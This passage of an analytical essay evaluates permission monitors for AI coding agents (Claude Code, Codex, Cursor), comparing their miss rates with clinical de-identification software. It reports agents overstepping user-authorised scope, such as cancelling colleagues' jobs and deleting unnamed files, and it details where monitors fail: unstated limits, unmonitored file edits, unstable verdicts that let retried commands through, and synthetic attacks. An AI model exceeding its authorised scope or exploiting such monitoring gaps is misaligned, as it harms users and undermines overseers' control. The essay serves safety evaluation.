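| Qwen Code | 35 | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The high miss rates for vague requests mostly reflect missing information. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in any earlier output, so even a careful human reviewer couldn't have known about it. A cautious monitor could have blocked every target the user hadn't named, but it would also have blocked much authorised work. The miss rates for stated limits are a best case, because Yang and colleagues took the limits from the benchmark's answer key and real users would state theirs less completely.

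More capable models didn't solve the problem. Codex's monitor missed 77 of 84 out-of-scope actions with its usual model and 82 with a stronger one. Claude Code's misses fell from ten of 24 to one, but only because the stronger model refused to answer in the second stage and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. Trębacz and colleagues had found stronger models better at judging risk and the user's intent. These results are compatible because a stronger model may interpret stated limits better but still has no information about unstated ones.

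Once the limits were explicit, seeing command output helped. Yang and colleagues gave nine models the same instructions and tested them on cancellations of jobs by number, where only the output of an earlier query shows who owns the job. The models missed 60% of the out-of-scope cancellations without the output and 4% with it. Anthropic's decision to withhold output therefore lowers recall in cases like "job abc123", but this experiment contained no planted instructions, so it couldn't measure the decision's benefit.

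Codex's monitor sometimes made the reverse of the error Anthropic describes. It rates how well the user authorised an action and how risky the action is. In one run with stated limits, it rated authorisation as low for 76 of the 84 out-of-scope actions. It blocked all 46 of these that it rated high-risk but allowed 16 of the 30 it rated medium-risk, usually on the grounds that the action was small or reversible. Better information about consent wouldn't have prevented these misses, because the monitor had already rated authorisation as low.

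Stated limits also change what the agent does. When Yang and colleagues reran all the tasks with limits, none of the three agents proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 attempts. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026), a benchmark of 500 harmless tasks, had already found that Claude Code's rate of overeager behaviour rose from 0.0% to 17.1% on otherwise matching tasks that didn't state what the user had consented to. This makes test sets hard to build, because requests with clear limits produce few dangerous actions and vague ones produce many actions whose labels people can reasonably dispute.

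Anthropic now requires approvals to be specific, according to its current documentation. Telling the agent "you can force-push" (overwrite a branch's history) doesn't lift a block unless the user also names the branch. An approval normally covers one action. A limit such as "don't push" stays in force until the user withdraws it, although the monitor can lose it if Claude Code shortens a long conversation and drops that message. These rules address the misses Anthropic described in March, but they will also block some actions that users meant to approve.

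### Verdicts that change between runs

A monitor built on a language model can allow an action on one run and block it on another. Gomes and McPeak looked for this while testing Cursor's monitor. They took about 12 hours of the company's own coding sessions, removed common duplicates and labelled the remaining 6,122 items. They also invented cases in which an agent might read secrets, touch live customer systems or follow untrusted instructions. They then ran cases repeatedly, and if the monitor allowed an action six times and blocked it four, for example, they usually concluded that the monitor's instructions were unclear and tightened them.

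Running a monitor repeatedly on the same action can reveal unclear instructions, but it doesn't measure recall, because the monitor can allow a dangerous action every time. Gomes and McPeak report that about 7% of chats are interrupted at least once, which measures how much the monitor disrupts users, not how well it protects them.

Yang and colleagues' results show how much unstable verdicts can affect a small test. Claude Code's monitor checked the same 24 out-of-scope actions three times with the same model and missed 13, 10 and 16 of them, so its measured miss rate was 54%, 42% or 67%, depending on the pass. Anthropic's own figures may also involve repeated runs. Nine misses out of 52 would give 17%, but no whole number of misses gives the first stage's 6.6%, since three would give 5.8% and four would give 7.7%. An average over several runs would explain the 6.6%.

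Instability also helps an agent that retries, because even an exact repeat of a blocked command may get through. Older de-identification programs don't have this weakness, because text patterns and trained taggers normally give the same output for the same note.

The labels can change as well. Whenever Cursor revised what its monitor should block, Gomes and McPeak had to relabel or rebuild the test set, or they would have been scoring the new monitor against the old policy. In March, Anthropic's default rules blocked an agent from pushing code directly to a project's main branch. The current rules allow this unless something else about the push is dangerous, such as a password in the code. Approving the same push could therefore have been a miss in March and be correct now. De-identification labels vary in a similar way, since the age of a 70-year-old is an identifier in one collection of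 notes and not in another.

### Newer figures and outside testing

Each of these developers tested its own product against its own policy, on cases it had collected or written. *Overeager Coding Agents* similarly complains that vendors' tests cover one agent on a closed set of cases. An outsider can't check the labels or run a competitor's monitor on Anthropic's 52 actions. The developers have access to real sessions that outsiders lack, and Anthropic published an unflattering miss rate. But a company decides which results to put in the headline, as OpenAI did with its 99.3%.

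In August 2026 Anthropic reported results that partly address this. Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions and shared the successful ones with Anthropic. Anthropic then gave the monitor more information, such as whether a code repository was public. Apollo retested the monitor on attacks Anthropic had never seen. The monitor caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across the shared and unseen attacks together, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

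The 7% miss rate is probably a little low even for attacks of this kind, because it includes the attacks Anthropic used to improve the monitor. Anthropic also warns against treating it as the miss rate on real traffic. In a separate study of human reviewers, the monitor blocked 89% of planted dangerous commands.

Neither result updates the 17% miss rate on overeager actions, because neither measures actions that an agent took in good faith during real work. The monitor has also changed since March. It now runs on Claude Sonnet 5 by default, reads the project's standing instructions, and sees whether there is unsaved work before a command that could destroy it. Its miss rate may be lower now, but Anthropic would have to test the new version on real cases, preferably more than 52, to find out.

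## Stress tests, human comparisons and production records of monitors

Within weeks of the release of Anthropic's monitor, researchers from Hong Kong and Zurich tested it on deliberately ambiguous requests. In their test, 81% of the dangerous actions went through, whereas the monitor had missed 17% in Anthropic's own test set. Anthropic has since published more favourable results from a comparison with human reviewers and from records of real sessions. Each of these figures measures something slightly different, so comparing them requires knowing which actions each one counted.

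### 128 ambiguous requests

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, wrote 128 requests covering four chores: cancelling jobs on a shared computing cluster, deleting old files from cloud storage, deleting old code branches and restarting unhealthy services. They varied how explicit the instruction was, how many things it could apply to, and whether it concerned a test system or a live one. The user's wording ranged from naming the job to be cancelled to remarking that the stale jobs in a range of ticket numbers could use some attention.

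Each request had an answer key listing the targets the agent could change. Everything else, such as a colleague's job with a similar name, was off limits. The agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, worked in an isolated container with imitation command-line tools, so it couldn't damage anything real. It attempted 253 actions that changed something, and 142 of them counted as dangerous because they affected a target outside the key.

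| | Blocked | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions | 27 | 115 | 142 |
| Harmless actions | 22 | 89 | 111 |

The miss rate is 81.0% (115 of 142), with a 95% confidence interval of 73.8% to 87.4%. Ji and colleagues calculated the interval by resampling whole requests, because actions in response to the same request are likely to have the same outcome.

Another language model, Claude Opus, labeled the actions by comparing them with the key. A person checked 50 of the labels and agreed with 44. Reversing the other six would lower the miss rate only to 79.6%, but if people disagreed with all the labels at the same rate, 12%, about 30 would be in doubt. Even so, most of the 115 misses would have to be mislabeled to bring the miss rate near 17%.

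### Coverage and recall calculated separately

The 81% combines two kinds of failure. Of the 253 actions, 93 (36.8%) were edits to files in the project folder, which Claude Code allows without consulting the monitor. Fifty-one of these edits were dangerous. The monitor therefore saw 91 of the 142 dangerous actions and blocked 27 of them:

coverage = 91 ÷ 142 = 64.1%

recall on the dangerous actions the monitor saw = 27 ÷ 91 = 29.7%

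end-to-end recall = 64.1% × 29.7% = 19.0%

If the monitor judged edits as well as it judged commands, sending it every edit would have raised end-to-end recall only to about 30%, and it would have wrongly blocked about 13 of the 42 harmless edits. With the same gap in coverage, a monitor that caught every harmful action it checked would have had an end-to-end recall of 64%, so poor recall on the checked actions was a larger problem in this test than the gap in coverage.

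The balance differed greatly between the chores, as we can work out from the counts that Ji and colleagues give for each.

| Chore | Dangerous actions | Coverage | Recall on those seen | End-to-end recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancelling jobs | 32 | 94% | 50% | 47% |
| Deleting stored files | 84 | 42% | 17% | 7% |
| Deleting branches | 22 | 100% | 23% | 23% |
| Restarting services | 4 | 100% | 25% | 25% |
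| All | 142 | 64% | 30% | 19% |

Deleting stored files accounts for 59% of the dangerous actions, so it dominates the pooled figure just as dates dominate the 2014 de-identification corpus. For the other three chores combined, coverage was 97% and end-to-end recall was 36%.

The low coverage for stored files is probably partly due to the test environment. When the agent couldn't find the usual storage command, it edited "objects.json", a file in the project folder that the simulated storage system used to record its contents. With real cloud storage, the provider keeps that record, so editing a local copy would delete nothing. But some project files do control live systems. For example, a program may create or remove a company's servers based on a file that lists them. The user's later review is part of Anthropic's reason for exempting project edits, but it is a weaker safeguard if another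 program acts on the file first.

The monitor blocked 29.7% of the dangerous actions it saw and 31.9% of the harmless ones, so a block did not indicate that an action was out of scope. Yang and colleagues reused the 128 requests in November to test three products' monitors. They also found no statistically significant difference between how often the monitors blocked authorised actions and how often they blocked out-of-scope ones.

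In the April test, the monitor blocked a larger share of actions on live systems, where a mistake would do more damage, than on test systems. It blocked 25% of dangerous actions on live systems and 12% on test systems, but it also blocked 35% of harmless actions on live systems and 9% on test systems. It was not much better on live systems at identifying which actions the user had authorised.

Ji and colleagues also suggest that the monitor's verdict on a command depends on how sweeping the command looks. The monitor missed 94% of dangerous actions when the request named one target and 78% when the request was broadest. The evidence for this is thin, because the confidence intervals for the two figures overlap (83% to 100% and 66% to 89%), although Ji and colleagues say they don't. Among job cancellations alone, the miss rate didn't fall steadily as requests became broader.

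The monitor made little difference to how often the agent completed these tasks without touching anything off limits. The rate was 29.7% without the monitor and 32.8% with it. All of the gain came from restarting services, where success rose from 44% to 59%. Success fell from 22% to 19% for deleting stored files and didn't change for the other two types of task.

### Is this domain shift?

Anthropic's 17% covers only actions that its monitor evaluated, so it should be compared with 70.3%, not 81.0%. That still leaves a gap of about 53 percentage points. Ji and colleagues attribute the gap to a different workload and say that their result doesn't contradict Anthropic's. Anthropic's 52 cases came from employees' ordinary work, in which an agent sometimes exceeded what the user had authorized. The 128 requests place permitted and forbidden targets next to each other and leave the user's limits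 vague.

They are right about the workload, but their account of the answer key is too generous. They describe the key as mechanically applying the wording of each request, but in the broadest requests they changed "my stale jobs" to "the stale jobs", and the key still permitted only the user's own jobs. A sensible colleague could easily take "the stale jobs" to mean everybody's. Yang and colleagues traced most of the out-of-scope actions in their own runs to unstated limits of this kind.

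A de-identification program can lose recall at a new hospital because the vocabulary, the format or the definition of an identifier has changed. Vocabulary explains little of what Claude Code's monitor missed, since the agent mostly used standard commands that a language model knows well. The file edits are a change of format, and they account for the gap in coverage. The definition matters most, since the monitor missed far fewer of the same actions once Yang and colleagues stated the user's limits. The nearest medical parallel is the Stanford model whose measured recall on ages fell sharply on a corpus with different labelling rules. But that model had found most of the ages, so its low score did little harm, whereas an agent that cancels a colleague's job does real harm.

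The comparison with domain shift fails in one respect. The Florida notes in the transfer test were a sample of what a Florida hospital actually processes, but no company's traffic consists entirely of borderline requests. In that way the 128 requests are more like the surnames that Pham and colleagues chose because they resembled minerals and place names. They show how badly a monitor can do on hard cases, and its overall miss rate then depends on how common the hard cases are. Suppose it misses 17% of ordinary dangerous actions and 70% of ambiguous ones:

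overall miss rate = 17% × share of ordinary cases + 70% × share of ambiguous cases

The miss rate would be about 22% if a tenth of a company's dangerous actions were ambiguous in this way, and about 44% if half were.

The ambiguous share could be large even at a company where most requests are clear, because agents overstep much more often when a request is vague. In the runs by Yang and colleagues, Claude Code and Codex never proposed an out-of-scope action when the user named the target. With the broadest wording, Claude Code proposed one for 31% of requests and Codex for 75%. A transfer test like those used in medicine would involve running the same monitor on ordinary sessions from several companies and having people who know each company label the actions.

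### What has changed since April

Ji and colleagues tested an early version of the monitor. Anthropic released it on 24 March as a research preview for one subscription plan (*Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026) and made it generally available on 10 July. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode has been the built-in default on every plan since version 2.1.283.

Anthropic's current documentation, *Choose a permission mode*, lists two newer rules that address tasks in the April test. The monitor now blocks commands on a shared cluster that affect more than the resource the user named, such as a command that also affects other people's jobs. It also blocks the deletion of a database or similar resource that the agent didn't create and the user didn't name. A company can't assume that these rules work as intended, but a monitor that applied them reliably would have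 blocked many of the 64 dangerous commands that it checked and allowed in April.

The monitor still doesn't check edits in the working folder, except those to a list of protected locations that includes version-control data, shell start-up files and Claude Code's own settings. *Shall We Approve?* (2026), which tested version 2.1.288, describes the same exemption. The monitor can stop some harmful edits later, because it checks whether changes that the agent commits or pushes would leak secrets or expose more of a system when they run.

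The November retest used version 2.1.311, in which the monitor missed 13 of 24 out-of-scope actions (54%) on its first pass. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 72%, so the apparent improvement over 70% may be due to chance. Yang and colleagues also used the form of the monitor that runs on the user's side. *Claude Code Auto Mode* reports that the monitor has run on Anthropic's servers by default since 19 September. If the two forms behave differently, the retest is weaker evidence about current sessions.

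The agent seems to have changed more than the monitor. Given the same 128 requests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 sent 91 dangerous actions to the monitor in April, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 sent 24 in November. The studies labelled actions differently, so the numbers aren't exactly comparable, but a drop this large probably means the newer agent oversteps less. If so, users are safer even if the monitor's recall hasn't improved.

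### People and the monitor on the same commands

Before monitors, the safeguard was a person who approved each command. To compare people with monitors, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. Once in each session, the software replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it. Anthropic then ran the monitor on the same commands.

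The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the monitor blocked 937 (89.0%). Anthropic also reports that the monitor blocked 800 commands that the testers approved and allowed six that they blocked. The other figures in the table are calculated from these by subtraction.

| | Monitor blocked | Monitor allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
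| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If every command had needed approval from both the person and the monitor, together they would have blocked 943 of 1,053. Adding the person therefore raises recall only from 89.0% to 89.6%, and requires interrupting someone for every command.

The person adds so little partly because people caught few commands overall, and partly because they tended to miss the same ones as the monitor. They blocked 15% of the commands that the monitor blocked but only 5% of those it allowed. If their misses had been unrelated to the monitor's, people would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands it missed instead of six, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The clinicians who marked up the Boston nursing notes also missed many of the same identifiers as one another, although on average each found a much larger share than the people reviewing commands did.

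Testers also blocked fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the monitor's recall stayed the same. Fading attention may not explain the whole decline, since testers who approve everything quickly reach the fiftieth prompt sooner. Even if every tester had continued to block 17% of the commands that the monitor missed, the tester and monitor together would have blocked only about 91% of all dangerous commands.

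The artificial setting could have made the testers more or less careful. They knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful, but the environment was built for the study and held none of their own data. They also weren't looking for dangerous commands, whereas the only job of people who annotate medical notes is to find identifiers. So the 13.6% is a better guide to how people behave while trying to get something else done than to how well they could review commands if that were their task.

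Some evidence suggests that users do pay attention when the question seems worth it. They reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting work, but only 3% of its requests to run a single command. Reviewing one plan may therefore protect a user better than answering dozens of prompts, although users probably rejected many of the plans for reasons unrelated to safety.

The experiment also favored the monitor. The commands were clearly dangerous and the testers hadn't asked for them, so consent was not in doubt. A user's main advantage over a monitor is knowing what they meant. For example, only the user can say whether the folder "backups_old" is still needed. A test made of such cases might show a larger benefit from asking the user.

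The 89% figure also doesn't measure how well the monitor separates dangerous commands from harmless ones, because Anthropic gives no false-positive rate for these sessions. A monitor that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic doesn't report how many different commands the testers saw, either. If the vendor used only a handful, a monitor that always missed one of them would repeat the same miss many times, and the 1,053 trials would be a much smaller test of the monitor than of the people.

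### An opponent who adapts

An attacker can study which attacks a monitor missed and write more like them. The miss rate can change quickly once the attacker and the developer respond to each other. In Anthropic's two-week pilot with Apollo Research, it fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened the monitor. The pilot's synthetic attacks covered data theft, other threats to safety and a broad range of failures.

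The new version also missed some attacks that the old one had stopped. If 12% of Apollo's held-out attacks succeeded against the old version, about 6% would still succeed against the new one, along with nearly 2% that had previously failed. Almost a quarter of the new version's misses would then be new, and a developer who retested only the old misses would not find them.

Anthropic had never seen the attacks that Apollo kept back, so the improvement didn't come only from memorising examples. But Apollo hadn't designed those attacks against the new version, and recall against an opponent depends on which side adapted last and how long it had. If Apollo had spent another two weeks looking for weaknesses in the new version, the miss rate on its next collection might have been lower than 7%, back at 12%, or higher.

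In de-identification, nobody adapts to the program's errors. Patients don't change their names because a program tends to miss them, and nurses don't study its errors before writing their notes. Burkin ran the program deid on half of the Boston nursing notes in 2026, 18 years after its developers described it, and it still found 97% of the identifiers. A hospital's notes do change as its staff, drugs and forms change, but nobody makes those changes to exploit the program's weaknesses.

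De-identification is a better guide to how well a monitor catches agents that overstep in good faith, because those agents aren't trying to evade it. Even for these agents, recall may soon change. Newer agents propose fewer dangerous actions, but the ones they still propose may be harder to recognise. A monitor could then miss a larger share of harmful actions even as their number falls.

### Harm in real sessions

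Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to let the company analyse their data. A model rated each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm and, separately, for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant something like deleting rows from a live database, and 10 meant irreversible harm to a whole company.

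Among flagged sessions in which users approved actions manually, 6.3% contained a harmful action of severity 7 or more that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of flagged auto mode sessions. Anthropic reports that the rate was lower in auto mode at every severity it tested.

These records cover real work and real damage, including damage from actions that never reached the monitor. They don't give a recall figure, because that would require counting the dangerous actions that the monitor blocked as well as those that went ahead. They also cover only flagged sessions. Auto mode looks safer among those sessions, but the order reverses across all sessions if the pipeline flags auto mode sessions more than 2.6 times as often as manual ones. Suppose it flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions. Serious unrequested harm would then occur in about 6.3 of every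 10,000 manual sessions and 7.2 of every 10,000 auto mode sessions, making manual approval look slightly safer. Anthropic doesn't publish the flagging rates or the number of sessions, so we can't rule this out or calculate a confidence interval.

The two groups of users may also differ. Auto mode was still optional in May and June, and people who chose it may have been more experienced or may have kept manual approval for their riskiest projects. Either difference would make auto mode look safer than it is. However, auto mode also lets an agent work longer without stopping, which gives it more chances to cause harm in each session and would make auto mode look more dangerous than it is.

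"Manual approval" also describes many users' behavior only loosely. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some time either turned off permission checks or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands. Some harm in the manual group may therefore have come from commands that no person saw. The comparison is still useful for evaluating the product, because auto mode replaces these habits, but it is weaker evidence about how the monitor compares with people who read every prompt.

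Counts of blocked actions are harder still to interpret. Anthropic cites a customer, the payroll company Gusto, where about 10% of sessions since mid-May had included at least one block, as evidence that the monitor was doing real work. But Anthropic's own test in March gave a false-positive rate of 0.4%. At that rate, a session with 26 harmless actions for the monitor to review has a 10% chance of at least one wrongful block:

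1 − 0.996²⁶ ≈ 10%

The monitor could therefore produce Gusto's figure without catching anything dangerous. Individual cases are more persuasive than that figure. In one session at Anthropic, the monitor stopped an agent from killing processes across about 2,000 units of a computing cluster and shutting down training jobs on hundreds of graphics processors. This shows that the monitor sometimes prevents serious damage, but a list of such catches can't show how much it misses.

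### Recall by kind of failure

If monitors resemble de-identification programs, they will often miss some kinds of harm even when their overall recall is high. Benchmarks for guard models, which read a record of an agent's work and judge whether it was safe, are beginning to test this. Most of these benchmarks contain a much higher proportion of unsafe records than a real monitor would see. *RePolicy* (2026) evaluates guards on six benchmarks, including one with 500 unsafe and 500 safe records and another whose 2,653 records are all unsafe. A guard that flagged every record would have perfect recall on the second.

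*HINTBench* (Wang, Hou et al., 2026) provides some of the most detailed figures by category. Its 596 records of agents at work average 24 steps each. Nobody attacks the agent in these records, and any harm comes from its own mistakes. Most are synthetic. Sixty are reconstructions based on safety audits of office agents, and half of those are unsafe, with six cases of each kind of failure.

The table gives results for two general language models, which are now several releases old. The models had to classify each reconstructed record as a whole as safe or unsafe. In the synthetic records, they had to identify the risky step, and Wang and colleagues counted any answer within three steps of it as correct.

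| Kind of failure | Unsafe records caught, GPT-5.5 | Unsafe records caught, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Risky steps missed, GPT-5.5 | Risky steps missed, Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acting beyond what the user authorised | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 28% | 25% |
| Relying on a tool or permission the agent lacks | 4 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 46% | 38% |
| Making unsupported factual claims | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 62% | 64% |
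| Skipping a required check | 4 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 48% | 49% |
| Losing track of what has been done | 6 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 43% | 31% |

Across the five kinds, each model caught 26 of the 30 unsafe records (87%). Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught only three of the six on tools and permissions (50%), but with so few records, its true recall could be anywhere from about 12% to 88%. Even six out of six is compatible with a true recall of 54%. The step results come from a larger set and differ clearly between categories, but the ranking of categories is different. Both models caught every reconstructed record with a false factual claim, yet missed more than 60% of the steps with such claims in the synthetic records. A model can detect that something went wrong in a record without finding the step where it happened.

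The models did best on unauthorised actions, although Anthropic traced most of its monitor's misses to errors about consent. They probably did well because limits in this benchmark tend to be explicit. In one record, the user tells the agent not to cancel a meeting and the agent cancels it anyway. Wang and colleagues also kept only records that all three annotators had accepted. The annotators were unanimous on 71% of the candidates, so the benchmark leaves out many of the cases on which people disagree. The 128 requests by Ji and colleagues concentrate on such cases.

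A monitor has to judge an action when it happens, without the later events that can serve as clues in a finished record. In a further test closer to these conditions, Wang and colleagues cut each unsafe record off after its first risky action. Recall fell from 88% to 40% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 86% to 45% for GPT-5.5. Both models also raised fewer false alarms on the shortened records, so part of the fall came from a greater tendency to answer "safe". High recall on complete records is therefore poor evidence that a model could block the same mistakes in time.

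Purpose-built guards did worse than the general models when Wang and colleagues ran each guard with its standard instructions. ShieldGemma-9B, which Google researchers built to moderate text, caught one of the 400 unsafe synthetic records. AgentDoG-Qwen-7B caught 96% of them but also flagged 93% of the safe ones. It still had the highest accuracy of any guard, at 73%, because three-quarters of the synthetic records are unsafe. Better instructions might improve these results considerably, as they did for the hospital abbreviations in Texas.

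Trained people in HINTBench caught 94.5% of the same unsafe records and wrongly flagged 11% of the safe ones. The paid testers in Anthropic's experiment caught 13.6% of dangerous commands. The tasks are too different to compare directly, but the people in HINTBench knew what to look for and had nothing else to do. The testers' low recall was therefore likely due more to their situation than to an inability to recognise dangerous commands.

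## What small miss rates add up to at scale

Agents take so many actions that a monitor can let thousands of dangerous ones through even if it catches far more than a distracted person would. Similarly, a hospital de-identification program with 99% recall, run on a million notes containing 22 identifiers each, leaves about 220,000 identifiers in the text. The harm depends on whether these are spread across many notes or concentrated in a few, whether a reader can recognise them, and who can read the notes.

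### Two formulas

The first formula gives the number of misses to expect:

expected misses = volume × base rate × miss rate

Volume is the number of items the system reads, so volume times base rate is the number it should catch. In the example, the program should catch 22 million identifiers, so a 1% miss rate means it misses 220,000. The formula holds whether the misses are spread evenly or concentrated in a few notes.

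A single phone number can expose a patient, so it also matters how likely a note is to contain any miss at all. Suppose a note has k identifiers, and missing one of them makes the program neither more nor less likely to miss another. The program then catches all k with probability recallᵏ, which gives the second formula:

chance of at least one miss = 1 − recallᵏ

For a monitor, k could be the number of dangerous actions that one agent attempts in a session or that all of a company's agents attempt in a year.

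| Items to catch (k) | 95% recall | 99% recall | 99.9% recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14% | 3% | 0.3% |
| 22 | 68% | 20% | 2% |
| 412 | over 99.9% | 98% | 34% |

### A check against records from Alabama

The last row comes from a real collection of 3,617 documents about 165 patients of the University of Alabama at Birmingham, which Osborne, Trotter and colleagues (2025) used in *A Markov Chain Replacement Strategy for Surrogate Identifiers*. They counted only "critical" identifiers, such as patients' names, phone numbers and medical record numbers, any one of which may be enough to identify somebody. They assumed a miss rate instead of running a de-identification program, randomly picked which identifiers to miss, and averaged the results of 1,000 simulations.

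Under standard replacement, the software substitutes the same invented name for a patient throughout a document, so any real name it misses stands out. The researchers therefore counted a single miss as a leak. At a miss rate of 0.1%, 27.1% of the documents leaked.

The documents contain 1,489,362 critical identifiers, an average of about 412 each, and the formula gives a 34% chance of at least one miss in a document with 412. The simulated figure of 27.1% is lower because the number of critical identifiers per document ranges from two to 2,545, and a document with twice as many identifiers is less than twice as likely to contain a miss. The median document has 224, for which the formula gives 20%, so the simulated figure is about what we should expect.

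The study's abstract also pairs a leak rate of 94.2% with a miss rate of 0.5%, which is inconsistent with the formula if misses are random. At that miss rate, the share of documents that leak can't exceed 87%, the formula's value for the average document. An earlier version of the study, *BRATsynthetic* (Osborne, O'Leary and colleagues, 2022), pairs 94.2% with a miss rate of 5%, which fits the formula and is almost certainly correct.

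These leak rates are unusually high because a footer on every page of Alabama's discharge notes repeats the patient's name and record number. Discharge summaries from another hospital had only 6.8 critical identifiers on average, so a miss rate of 0.1% would expose fewer than 1% of the summaries.

The assumption that misses are random also fits the footer poorly, because a real program would probably either remove the footer from every page or miss it on every page.

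### When misses cluster

Clustering doesn't change the expected number of misses, but it changes how many notes they affect. If every note has 20 identifiers and a program has an average recall of 95%, it will miss an average of one identifier per note, whether the misses are spread evenly or concentrated in a few notes.

| How the misses fall | Notes with at least one miss | Misses per affected note |
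|---|---|---|
| 95% recall on every note | 64% | 1.6 |
| 100% recall on half the notes, 90% on the rest | 44% | 2.3 |
| Everything missed in 5% of notes, nothing in the rest | 5% | 20 |

In practice, misses cluster to some degree. *A unified framework for evaluating the risk of re-identification* (Scaiano, Middleton and colleagues, 2016) reports how often a rule-based program missed at least two indirect identifiers in the same record of the 2006 corpus. Two of these, such as a date and a postcode, may together point to one person. A formula that assumed independent misses predicted that at least two would be missed in 47% of records, but the actual figure was 37%.

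The Yellow Card reports show a similar gap. The 71 reports with names contained 2.5 name words on average, so a recall of 87% should have left part of a name in up to 30% of them, but only 18% leaked. Some of the gap arises because the reports vary in length, but the model also tended to miss neighbouring words together, such as both words of one patient's full name.

If the agents at each of 100 companies attempt 20 dangerous actions in a year, and monitors catch 95% of them on average, about 100 actions get through in total. If the misses are independent, about 64 companies suffer at least one, mostly one or two each. If the monitor instead fails completely on the unusual systems of five companies and works perfectly elsewhere, those five suffer all 100. The average recall is still 95%, but it doesn't describe the risk to those five companies, and the other 95 have no reason to suspect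 a problem.

### How many misses do harm?

Most misses, however, may do little harm. The Yellow Card study is good evidence for this, because Meldau and colleagues counted the leaks and also examined what each one revealed.

Their model's recall was 94% on words of more than three characters but 75% on shorter ones, such as initials. Text leaked from 13 of the 71 reports with names, so recall counted by report was 82%. An expert judged that only three of the 13 leaks could identify somebody, one directly and two indirectly. The expert was one of the researchers but didn't yet know the details of the model. In three of the 13 reports, it was doubtful that the leaked text was a name. One leak was "Person A", which the annotators had labelled as a precaution.

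So three of the 5,042 reports, or about one in 1,700, could have been used to identify someone, which supports the reply. But 13 leaks are too few to estimate precisely what share of leaks is harmful. The observed share is 23%, and the true share could be anywhere from about 5% to 54%. Even a low rate also adds up over many reports. The Yellow Card scheme had received 124,420 reports through its website and apps by late November 2020. At the same rates, about 320 of these would leak part of a name and about 74 could identify someone, 25 of them directly.

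The worst leak, a full name, would have been hard to predict. The name was of Indian origin, so the researchers replaced it with other names, including several Indian ones. The model caught them all except the "John" in "John Smith". It also caught the original name in a different report. The miss seems to have come from the combination of that name and that context, which testing names and contexts separately wouldn't reveal.

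Meldau and colleagues judged the model good enough for routine use, provided that the reports go only to trusted medicine-safety organisations. They suggest that a person could also review every report in which the model flags a possible name, about 3% of the total. That review could still miss eight of the 13 leaking reports. The model had found no name words in those eight, so a reviewer would have seen them only if the model had flagged something else in them by mistake.

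### Leak, recognition and access

The condition about trusted organisations treats a miss as only the first step towards harm. Ford, Pillinger and colleagues (2025), in *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text*, turn this idea into a formula, building on the work of Scaiano and colleagues:

risk of identification = chance of a leak × chance that an attacker recognises the leak × chance that the attacker gets access to the text

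They estimate the first factor at 1% to 3%, based on the recall of the best programs, and the other two near zero. They conclude that the risk is extremely low when a hospital replaces identifiers with realistic invented ones and keeps the text in a secure environment.

The estimate of the first factor is too low for a whole record, because the miss rate of 1% to 3% applies to each identifier. A record with 22 identifiers has a 20% to 49% chance of at least one leak under the second formula. Scaiano and colleagues had already made this correction. In their test on the 2006 corpus, the program found 80% of direct identifiers (such as names, phone numbers and record numbers) but found all of them in only 19% of records.

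The conclusion therefore depends heavily on recognition and access, which need separate evidence.

### Hiding a missed name among invented ones

The invented replacements are called surrogates. If a program replaces "Ruth Hallam" with "[NAME]" in nine places and misses the tenth, any reader can see that Hallam is the patient's real name. If it writes "Joan Pickering" in those nine places instead, the reader finds two surnames and may not know which is real. *The Stanford Medicine data science ecosystem for clinical and translational research* reports that Stanford uses surrogates so that any names its program, TiDE, misses won't stand out.

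*Hiding in plain sight* (Carrell, Malin and colleagues, 2013) suggested that surrogates could raise the effective recall of programs that find 94% to 98% of identifiers to above 99%. Later attacks on text with surrogates exposed more leaks than that estimate implies. Osborne and colleagues cite one study in which human readers failed to spot about 70% of the leaks, and another in which an attacker using machine learning exposed two-thirds of them. In the second attack, called a parrot attack, the attacker imitates the hospital's de-identification process on the released text and examines whatever the imitation misses.

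| Recall of the program | Effective recall if an attacker spots 30% of leaks | If an attacker spots 67% |
|---|---|---|
| 94% | 98.2% | 96.0% |
| 98% | 99.4% | 98.7% |

Surrogates still remove between a third and two-thirds of the exposure, with little downside. But only a program that was already very good would exceed 99%, and only against human readers.

The protection may also be weakest for the people whose names are missed most often. Many programs miss names from some ethnic groups more often than names from others. When its developers described it, Stanford's software matched surrogates to a patient's gender but not to ethnicity, so an unusual name left among common American ones may be easy to pick out.

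Osborne and colleagues tried to make surrogates hide leaks better by varying them within a document. If a patient called Sandy is mentioned six times, standard replacement might use "Sara" each time. Their method starts with an invented name and, at each later mention, either repeats the last one or picks a new one with equal probability, which might produce Sara, Sara, Ann, Maria, Maria, Maria. They count a leak only if the real name remains more times than the most repeated surrogate appears, so in this example "Sandy" could be missed three times without standing out.

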